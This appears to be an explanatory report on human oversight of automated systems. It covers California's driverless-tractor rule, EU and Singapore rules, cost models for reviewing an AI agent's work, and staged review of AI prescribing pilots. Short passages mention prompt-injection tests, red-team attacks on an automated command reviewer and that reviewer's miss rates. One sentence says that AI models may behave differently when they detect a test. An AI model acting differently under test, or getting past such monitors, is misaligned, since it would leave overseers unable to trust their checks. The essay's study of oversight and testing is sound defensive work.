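California has an unusually strict rule on driverless farm machines. All self-propelled equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*. The operator can ride elsewhere on the machine if controls are within reach. The operator may also work from the ground if the machine follows a furrow at no more than 2 mph, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of the machine's path and any workers nearby.

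The main rule requires a human to be present but doesn't mention watching. The exception comes closer to requiring attention, because the human must have a good view. In 1999, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, went further with a policy that whoever holds the remote controls should do nothing but watch the tractor and the workers and warn the workers of danger.

The rule dates from 1977, long before tractors had cameras or satellite guidance. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, reports that it was meant to prevent rollovers and to stop people from jumping off moving machines. At that time, a "driverless" tractor was an ordinary one that crept along a furrow while its driver worked on the ground. *Driverless Tractors* (2001), a law review article, counts three deaths and two severe limb injuries from this practice between September 1996 and October 1997, all while workers were getting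 on or off a moving tractor. A driver who stays in the seat avoids that danger and can stop for someone who falls in front of the wheels.

Enforcement was weak. Cal/OSHA issued 92 citations between 1990 and 1997, with fines totaling $117,125, but appeals cut that to $12,785, or about $139 per citation.

In 1996, 81 growers asked to use an emergency stop switch in place of a driver. They argued that the driver of a furrow-guided tractor is really a passenger, who gets bored and can't see the crew behind. People who supervised a simulated sprayer also grew bored, which supports the growers' point about attention. But a driver can see someone in front of the tractor, which a crew working behind it can't. The state rejected the request without ruling on safety, because the growers had not properly notified their employees.

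### The refusals of 2019 and 2022

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), which later wrote the manufacturers' levels, asked the state to allow automated machines with no operator on board as long as people followed the manufacturer's instructions.

Cal/OSHA asked AEM for examples of those instructions, places where such machines were in use, and any injury data. AEM replied that none of this existed yet. Cal/OSHA then consulted Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, who builds self-driving farm vehicles. *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019) reports that Vougioukas doubted sensors would reliably protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. He thought farming in general still needed a human on board to intervene. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019),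 which writes the state's workplace safety rules, refused the petition that May.

The second petition came in December 2021 from Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run with or without a driver. Monarch offered much more detailed conditions. The technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then run for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on board, while a remote operator on site received an alert about each obstacle. A single close call at either stage would prevent it from advancing. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet of it.

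Those trials would have been useful but too short to show that the tractor was safe. A machine that has an incident every 170 hours on average still has about a 5% chance of running for 500 hours without one. Cal/OSHA likewise found the existing data too limited to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board recommended setting up an advisory committee, but the board refused the petition in June 2022 and called new rules premature. The vote was 3 to 4, according to Precision Farming Dealer.

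The board said it would wait for results from an experiment that Cal/OSHA had approved in 2021, which let two employers run Monarch's tractors without drivers. Agri-Pulse reported that Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, later dismissed the experiment because no workers had been in the fields while the tractors ran.

### Empty fields

Cal/OSHA said in a 2024 memo that driverless machines could operate as long as no workers were in the zone of danger. An agricultural commissioner told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that Cal/OSHA allows this because it has no authority over a field without employees, which isn't a place of employment. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed that explanation to the newspaper.

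A tractor can legally run with a person at the controls or with nobody near it. Oddly, if it is too fast for the furrow exception, it can't run with a supervisor walking beside it. That supervisor might be better placed than a driver to notice a worker in danger.

In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to set up the committee it had refused two years earlier. Growers, manufacturers, unions and engineers met three times. They found almost no data on injuries from driverless tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. The staff then set out four options:

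- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing;
- have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before it goes into use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- make no new rule for now.

On 20 November 2025, the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and asked for a faster solution, according to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025). Growers and manufacturers also appealed to the governor and the legislature, and agreed with legislative leaders on a compromise that would have allowed driverless machines on farms throughout California and required reports on injuries and lost jobs. But the legislature left the compromise out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August 2026. The California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) attributes the omission to union opposition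 and says that California is still the only state with such a ban. At the end of August, the board had not given notice of any new rule, so the 1977 operator requirement was still in force.

### Whose safety

Regulators and unions are mainly concerned about people on foot. Crews that harvest lettuce or lay irrigation pipe walk beside moving machines. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which represents farmworkers, warns that dust, mud or branches could block or damage the sensors meant to protect them. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation objects that the evidence of safety comes from the industry.

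Growers and manufacturers are more concerned about the person on the tractor. A driver can die in a rollover or breathe in pesticide, and driverless tractors remove both risks. They also point out that the ban covers only farms, so similar machines already work without drivers in California's parks and along its roadsides. Driverless machines also save labour. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes one person in a pickup truck monitoring up to eight driverless sprayers. With eight, that person can give each sprayer an average of seven and a half minutes an hour.

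Both sides could be right, because the same machine can protect its driver and endanger the crew. To weigh the two effects, regulators would need to know how often each kind of accident happens with and without a driver. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, says unions wanted data from California farms, but that the current rule makes collecting it illegal. He is largely right about the rule's effect on work near people, which is the case in dispute. The reporting requirement might therefore have been the most useful part of the failed compromise, although David Harrison, a union representative on the board, had already objected to putting employees at risk to collect data.

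Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA raised a different objection in 2024. He told the board that robots would set the pace of work and push crews to work faster, causing more heat illness and strain injuries. Putting an operator at the controls doesn't determine who decides the pace, because a harvester's software can still set a speed that exhausts the crew.

California's rule also does little to keep people in charge of what happens to the crop, because it covers only performing and the small part of diagnosis that detects people in the way. A camera sprayer with a driver complies, even though its software decides which plants to spray. Quint Pottinger chooses the seed rate, depth and hours for his planter in Kentucky, but it would still break the rule if workers were nearby.

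### A supervisor who need not watch all the time

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) allows machines to work without an operator on board. It is the first European law to cover "autonomous mobile machinery", according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025). The term means mobile machinery that carries out its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without an operator's permanent involvement.

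The human supervises the machine and can be far away. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, and must alert the supervisor when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs intervention. The supervisory function lets the supervisor start the machine, stop it, or bring it to a safe position and state. The design must allow these commands only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

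The regulation doesn't require permanent surveillance, so the supervisor must pay attention mainly when the machine raises an alert. This resembles the passive supervision at level 4 of the manufacturers' scale, and it depends just as much on the machine detecting its own problems. If the machine doesn't raise an alert about a person hidden by tall maize, the supervisor has no particular reason to look at the screen.

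The regulation therefore relies heavily on the machine's sensors, and machines whose safety functions use machine learning need official certification. Piovaccari and colleagues found no internationally recognised way to certify field robots, but described two sets of tests that could be a starting point. In Japan, testers place obstacles the size of a seated person in front of and behind a tractor and check that it warns people and stops without touching the obstacles. French testers use a heated dummy of a child, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. They also test the sensors in fog and rain, and check whether the robot stays inside an irregular, whale-shaped field.

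These tests address Katten's concern about sensors more directly than a driver requirement does, though they can't cover every kind of mud or every way a worker might fall. Their scope is as narrow as the California rule's, so a robot could pass all of them and still pull up the crop instead of the weeds.

The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, and the 2006 directive it replaces applies until then. Piovaccari and colleagues give the date as 14 January, which was the date before a correction. Conventional tractors fall under a separate 2013 regulation that doesn't address autonomous vehicles, so a purpose-built weeding robot and a tractor with a driverless kit may face different rules for the same job.

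### The power to disagree

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers far more of the machine's thinking. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to do five things, as far as the circumstances call for them:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
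- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

A person who understands the system and can interpret its output is better able to check a diagnosis. The power to disregard the output applies to decision-making, and the power to stop the system applies to performing. Unlike the two machinery rules, Article 14 therefore covers all three phases and requires human judgement.

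But Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to judge an AI system's output, and seldom that they do so in a particular case. Suppose an AI agent ranks 500 job applicants and shows a recruiter the best 20. The recruiter has had training, knows about automation bias and can reject the whole list with one click. Nothing in Article 14 specifically requires the recruiter to read any of the other 480 applications, where the agent's worst mistakes may be. If the agent had wrongly rejected one in ten of those applicants, a random sample of 25 of their applications would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one mistake, though the recruiter would still have to recognise it.

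The requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a person can know about the bias and still follow bad advice.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds less if the second person sees the first one's answer or relies on the same blurred photograph.

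The Act has no category for AI agents, so whether it covers an agent depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people qualify for credit is normally high-risk, but one that repairs a web shop's payment code normally isn't, even if its mistakes could lose a lot of money. A general-purpose agent can become high-risk when a company gives it one of the listed purposes, and that company may then take on the provider's duties. The shop's owner should check the rules again before using the same agent to sort job applications.

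These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026, both the Parliament and the Council backed fixed later dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to the recruiter's agent.

### Checkpoints for agents

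Guidance written for AI agents is more specific about when a person should step in. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval.

The framework suggests placing human checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as making a payment. It also suggests them when an agent behaves unusually or would exceed a limit the user has set. In the web shop, the agent would need approval to send refunds or to spend more than the owner's $2,000 limit. It would also have to stop if it tried to open the payroll records, which are unrelated to missing orders.

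This is close to what the evidence on permission prompts supports. Because people can tire of alerts and trust an agent too much, the framework also recommends training them to spot common failures and auditing whether their oversight still works. An organisation could test this oversight with planted errors.

These checkpoints are much better at catching a risky action than a wrong diagnosis. When the agent reports that failed payments explain the missing orders, it hasn't spent money, deleted anything or opened an unusual file, so no checkpoint applies. The owner could add one by requiring approval of the diagnosis before the agent proposes a repair.

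| Rule | Phase | Required human act | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, main rule | Performing, and detecting people in the way | Be at the controls | Presence |
| California, slow furrow-guided machines | The same | Stay within 10 feet, with a good view | Presence and some attention |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | The same | Supervise from a distance; respond to alerts; stop the machine or make it safe | Attention when alerted |
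| EU AI Act, Article 14 | All three | Be able to understand, interpret, disregard and stop the system | The ability to judge |
| The same article, remote identification | Diagnosis | Two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it | Judgement |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Mostly decision-making and performing | Approve actions at set checkpoints | Judgement |

An operator's presence is much easier to inspect than their attention or judgement, because an inspector can see an empty seat from the road. But an operator at the controls may be looking at a phone, may see a fallen worker too late, or may not know that the sprayer is treating young crop plants as weeds. The equivalent rule for an AI agent is that a named person must click "approve", and a company can satisfy it with someone who approves everything. None of the binding rules in the table sets a minimum catch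 rate.

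## Dividing a limited amount of human attention between the phases

Where the law leaves the choice open, whoever deploys an AI agent has to decide which parts of its work to check. An owner who spends ten minutes answering permission prompts can't spend those minutes asking whether the agent has found the real problem. One way to compare checks is to estimate how much each minute of review saves on average:

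value per minute = chance of an error × loss avoided if the reviewer catches it there × catch rate ÷ minutes

The owner should start with the check that has the highest value and stop when the next minute would save less than it costs. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, a check has to save more than $1 for each minute it takes.

### Estimating the terms

The chance of an error at a step is the share of jobs in which that step goes wrong. If the owner looks back over 50 finished jobs and finds five wrong diagnoses, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is about 10%. This doesn't work for rare disasters, because a shop may finish hundreds of jobs without one. For those, the owner can try a low and a high guess and see whether the order of the checks changes.

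The loss avoided is the part of the damage that catching the error at that point would prevent. Suppose a wrong diagnosis delays the repair of a fault by a day, the fault loses 40 orders a day, and each order brings $10 of profit. Catching the error before the repair starts avoids a loss of $400, while catching it the next evening avoids almost none of that. The figure should exclude damage that a later check would prevent anyway, and include losses to other people, such as customers whose details leak.

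People easily overestimate the catch rate. In the experiment on hidden defects in code, most people who missed a defect were confident in their result. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch therefore gives a better estimate than asking reviewers how well they did.

The minutes of attention counted should include the time a person needs to get back to other work. Sixty prompts at ten seconds each take ten minutes. If the person also needs 20 seconds to regain concentration after each prompt, the total is 30 minutes, and the value per minute falls by two-thirds.

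The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer does by rejecting sound work. Suppose 90% of diagnoses are correct, the owner wrongly rejects 4% of those, and each wrong rejection wastes $50. That costs an average of $1.80 per job, or 36 cents per minute of a five-minute check. The loss is small in this example, but it could outweigh the benefit of checking a very accurate machine.

### The web shop in numbers

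Suppose the agent's work on the missing orders consists of a diagnosis, a plan and 60 actions. The figures in the example below are invented, except for two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which people caught 13.6% and the automated reviewer caught 89%. The last column shows the results if the worst action could cost $200,000 instead of $20,000.

| What the owner checks | Chance of an error | Loss avoided | Catch rate | Minutes | Value per minute | Value if the worst action costs $200,000 |
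|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10% | $400 | 50% | 5 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Plan | 5% | $600 | 40% | 4 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| All 60 actions | 0.5% for the whole set | $20,000 | 13.6% | 10 | $1.36 | $13.60 |
| Only the two irreversible actions | 0.5% for the pair | $20,000 | 50% | 2 | $25.00 | $250.00 |
| The same two, after an automated reviewer | 0.055% for the pair | $20,000 | 50% | 2 | $2.75 | $27.50 |

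Checking the diagnosis saves $20 on average (10% × $400 × 50%), or $4 a minute over five minutes. Checking all 60 actions saves $1.36 a minute. A harmful action could cost 50 times as much as a wrong diagnosis, but harmful actions are rare in this example and the owner would mistakenly approve most of them.

The fourth row covers a case where only two actions, both irreversible, could be harmful, perhaps a stock order that the supplier won't take back and a batch of refunds. The owner can then ignore the other 58 actions, which raises the value of checking to $25 a minute. Part of that increase comes from an untested assumption that people catch half of the errors when they have only two actions to read. But even with a catch rate of 13.6%, checking the two actions would be worth $6.80 a minute, more than any check in the first three rows.

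An automated reviewer changes the order again. If it stops 89% of harmful actions, the owner has only 11% of the original risk left to catch, and the value of checking the two actions drops to $2.75 a minute. The owner should then check the diagnosis first and the plan second. Making all three checks takes 11 minutes and saves the owner $37.50 on average, compared with $13.60 for an owner who has no automated reviewer and spends ten minutes on prompts.

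The $2.75 a minute may be too high, because the testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer had missed, compared with 13.6% overall. If the owner's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 50% to about 19%, checking the two actions would be worth only about $1 a minute.

Each further minute of a check is also worth less, since reviewers usually find the obvious errors first. Suppose the first two minutes on the diagnosis catch 35% of errors and the next three catch another 15%. The first two minutes are worth $7 each, but the next three are worth $2 each, less than the $3 a minute from reading the plan. The owner should therefore switch to the plan after two minutes and return to the diagnosis if there is time.

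### When one mistake could ruin the shop

If the agent can reach the whole customer database, its worst action might cost $200,000. Checking the two irreversible actions is worth $27.50 a minute even after the automated reviewer has checked them, far more than checking the diagnosis or the plan. The order of priority changes when the possible loss reaches about $29,000.

Even reading all 60 actions would be worth more than checking the diagnosis if there were no automated reviewer, but with one it would be worth less than 60 cents a minute, because people catch so few of the commands the reviewer lets through. A high possible loss is therefore a good reason to review a few irreversible actions carefully, but a weak reason to bring back a prompt for every action.

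The least certain number in the example is the 0.5% chance of a harmful action. With the $200,000 loss, checking the two actions after the automated reviewer would be worth $5.50 a minute if the real chance were 0.1%, and $110 a minute if it were 2%. The irreversible actions come first in both cases, so the owner doesn't need to know the exact chance. With the $20,000 loss, those values fall to 55 cents and $11, and the order depends on the guess.

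A 0.5% chance of losing $200,000 also has the same average loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but only the first could close the shop. An owner who couldn't survive the larger loss should give that risk more weight than the rule does, or reduce it. Half an hour spent setting up backups or removing the agent's access to the database may protect the shop better than any amount of reading.

### How much supervision pays on a farm

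Farm economists have studied a similar problem with crop robots, measuring supervision as a share of the time the robots spend working in the field.

*Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2022) modelled how much supervision would earn a farm the most profit if no law set a minimum. The best amount ranged from 13% to 85% of field time, depending on how often the robots needed help, where the supervisor was, and how many robots were working. A robot that keeps getting stuck can justify having a person in the field for most of the day, even where the law doesn't require one. Maritan and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a priority for manufacturers.

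The whole range is below the 100% that they say California and the European Union required at the time.

Requiring constant supervision affects small and large farms differently. In *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021) modelled the cost of growing wheat in England with supervision for 10%, 50% and 100% of field time. At 100%, a 66-hectare farm paid more per ton with autonomous machines than with conventional ones, while a 500-hectare farm still paid about £11 per ton less. The model assumed that one person could supervise all the robots on a farm, so an hour of a robot's work takes an hour of supervision on a farm with one robot but only 15 minutes on a farm with four.

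Some rules would remove that advantage. *How will regulation influence commercial viability of autonomous equipment* (Shockley, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) compared requiring one supervisor per machine with requiring one per fleet on grain farms in Kentucky. It also modelled California's 2 mph limit. Farmers normally plant maize at 4 to 6 mph, so at 2 mph someone would have to supervise for two to three times as long. The rules cut profits, and in some scenarios made autonomous machines a worse choice than conventional ones.

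Shockley and colleagues concluded that smaller farms could bear the rules more easily because they had more to gain from the machines. In the English model, however, constant supervision hurt small farms most. The two models cover different crops and machines, so it isn't safe to draw a general rule about farm size from either result.

On large American farms, autonomous machines may be unprofitable even if they need only a little supervision. Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025), in *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, simulated 72,026 scenarios for a maize and soybean farm in Indiana. They assumed that the machines needed human help for between 6 and 54 minutes of each hour, and only scenarios with 6 minutes came close to being profitable.

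Supervision wasn't the only obstacle. In the near-future scenario that Strine and colleagues considered most likely, autonomous machines needed 6 minutes of help an hour but still left the farm $63 a hectare worse off than conventional ones, mainly because of subscription fees. The value of handing work to a machine depends heavily on whether a person is available to do it instead. A farm that couldn't hire anyone could work only 42% of its land with conventional machines, so switching to autonomous ones made it about $1,550 a hectare better off.

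A robot can also save labour overall while taking more of the farmer's own time. *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) modelled a slow weeding robot on sugar beet farms in Bavaria. On an organic farm, the robot cut hired hand-weeding from 18 person-days a hectare to 2.7. But the family's work rose from about 0.8 person-days a hectare to 3.3–3.6, partly because the robot made 13 weeding passes and needed supervision and transport between fields. On a conventional farm, where the robot replaced most of the herbicide spraying, family work rose from about 0.45 person-days a hectare to 2.2–2.5.

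A business that uses AI agents could have the same problem if the agents do the routine work of several employees but only the owner can check it. The agents would then save the employees time but add to the owner's hours, which may be harder to replace.

Instead of watching a robot, a farmer could fence people out. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated that deer fencing would cost about £9,070 for a 4-hectare field and £136,050 for the 66-hectare farm, which would more than triple the farm's investment in growing crops with autonomous equipment. Restricting a software agent is often much cheaper. The web-shop agent can work in an isolated copy of the site, or use an account that can't issue refunds, so the owner has fewer dangerous actions to review.

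These farm models calculate the most profitable arrangement. They are useful for estimating what supervision costs, but a farmer's profit doesn't reflect all the harm from an injury to a worker or a passer-by. A regulator who counts that harm could reasonably require more supervision than a farmer would choose.

### Loosening review in stages

A new AI agent has no track record, so nobody can reliably estimate how often it will make mistakes. Reviewing its work closely at first protects people and builds that record. Once reviewers know more, they can spend less time on the agent.

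Utah has planned such a change in advance. In a pilot announced in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical products. It is one of three pilots the state added that month, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

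| Patients | What the physician does | Place on the ten-level scale | Error rate still plausible if every case so far was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 5 | Up to about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 7 | Up to about 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week | 8 | Depends on the size of the samples |

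The last column comes from a simple calculation. If the system made errors in 3% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A perfect record over 100 patients therefore makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, but it can't rule out 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases quickly gives this limit, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500.

This calculation counts only the errors that physicians notice. If they notice half, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% after 100 cases with no noticed errors. The calculation also treats all cases as alike. If the system had prescribed five treatments equally often, each would have only 20 cases, and the true error rate for any one treatment could be as high as 14%.

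Another pilot in Utah, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, partly deals with this second problem. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. A good record with one class therefore doesn't loosen the review of another. If all 250 renewals in a class are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that class is about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

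The Doctronic pilot also shows why it matters who reviews the system's decisions, since a company that wants to reach the next stage has a reason to judge its own system generously. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the first five months suggested that the system mostly agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviews. The state has since started an independent review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

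Whether 3% is low enough depends on how much harm an error can do. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin, so a physician who reviews the prescription a few days later can still limit the damage. Restricting prescriptions to a short list of skin treatments therefore makes it much easier to defend loosening review early. For a drug that could cause lasting harm, 100 cases would be far too few to justify loosening it. Even an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 errors in 10,000 patients.

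The Nolla pilot loosens review of the whole prescription at once, but it could loosen review of each phase separately. The short list of treatments limits how bad the system's choice can be, but the system could still mistake another skin condition for acne. Physicians could therefore keep confirming the diagnosis after they stop approving the choice of treatment.

The web-shop owner can also relax oversight one step at a time. Safin and Balta point out that adding a checkpoint changes the agent's level of autonomy only at that step. After 100 correct stock checks, the owner could stop reviewing them but still approve every refund. The owner should wait longer before switching to reviewing refunds after they are issued, because by then the money has gone.

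Because AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, later checks should be random and unannounced.

### When to tighten again

A staged plan also needs rules for going back a stage. Suppose a clinic accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 50 prescriptions a week. It could set a rule that it will go back to approving prescriptions before they are issued if a week's sample contains at least three errors. At a true error rate of 1%, this would happen in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, it would happen in about 46% of weeks, so the clinic would probably notice within two weeks.

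The clinic should tighten review after one serious error rather than wait for three. It can loosen review again once it understands the cause. Going back to approval for a week takes some of the physicians' time, but this is usually much less harmful than letting a dangerous fault continue.

A change to the system should also restart the count, because the earlier cases describe the old version. When Anthropic published a comparison of its automated reviewer with OpenAI's, it had to warn that the results might have changed, because OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before. A new tool or a different kind of work should restart the count too. If the web-shop agent has handled 500 orders from private customers correctly, its first order from a hospital should count as case 1.

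Finally, the owner should tighten review if the people or systems doing it get worse at catching errors, because a weekly sample that finds no errors is reassuring only if the reviewer would have noticed them.

### Testing the overseers

Planted errors can test the review of diagnoses and plans as well as commands. For the web shop, a tester could write a report attributing all 60 missing orders to failed payments, or a plan to order 4,000 units instead of 400. The tester should reveal the error as soon as the owner responds, before anyone acts on it. Some test items should contain no error, so that the test also measures how often the owner rejects sound work.

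About 96 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number comes from this formula, where c is the catch rate:

number of planted errors = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ margin²

The number of planted errors needed is largest when c is 50%, so that is the safe assumption before the test. For a margin of 10 points (0.1), the number is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 96. A margin of 20 points needs 24 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points needs 384. With Anthropic's 1,053 testers, the margin for the 13.6% figure was about 2 points. The estimate for commands that the automated reviewer had missed is much less certain because it comes from six catches out of 116. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

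An owner who met one planted error each working day would need nearly five months to get through 96. A company with 12 reviewers could give each of them eight, but this would measure the group's average and give little information about any individual.

Planting errors more often produces results sooner but makes the test less realistic, because people who expect errors look harder. That may partly explain why people did better in the experiment with four approval screens, where half the requests were unsafe, than in Anthropic's. To measure how someone performs on an ordinary day, a tester should keep planted errors rare and place some late in the session.

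Automated reviewers need the same kind of test. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, which inserted made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve its reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret was important because the reviewer might have improved only on the examples its developers had studied.

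Repeated tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which outside content contained hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded while the automated reviewer was on. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate, but the 720 attacks were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If the agent tends to respond the same way each time it sees a scenario, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

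The measured catch rate then replaces the guess in the rule. If the web-shop owner caught 20% of wrong diagnoses instead of 50%, checking the diagnosis would be worth $1.60 a minute. Checking the plan is worth $3 a minute, so it should then come first. If 96 planted errors gave a catch rate of 50%, the true rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, and the value of checking the diagnosis between $3.20 and $4.80 a minute. That whole range is above $3, so the owner wouldn't need to plant more errors to decide which to check first.
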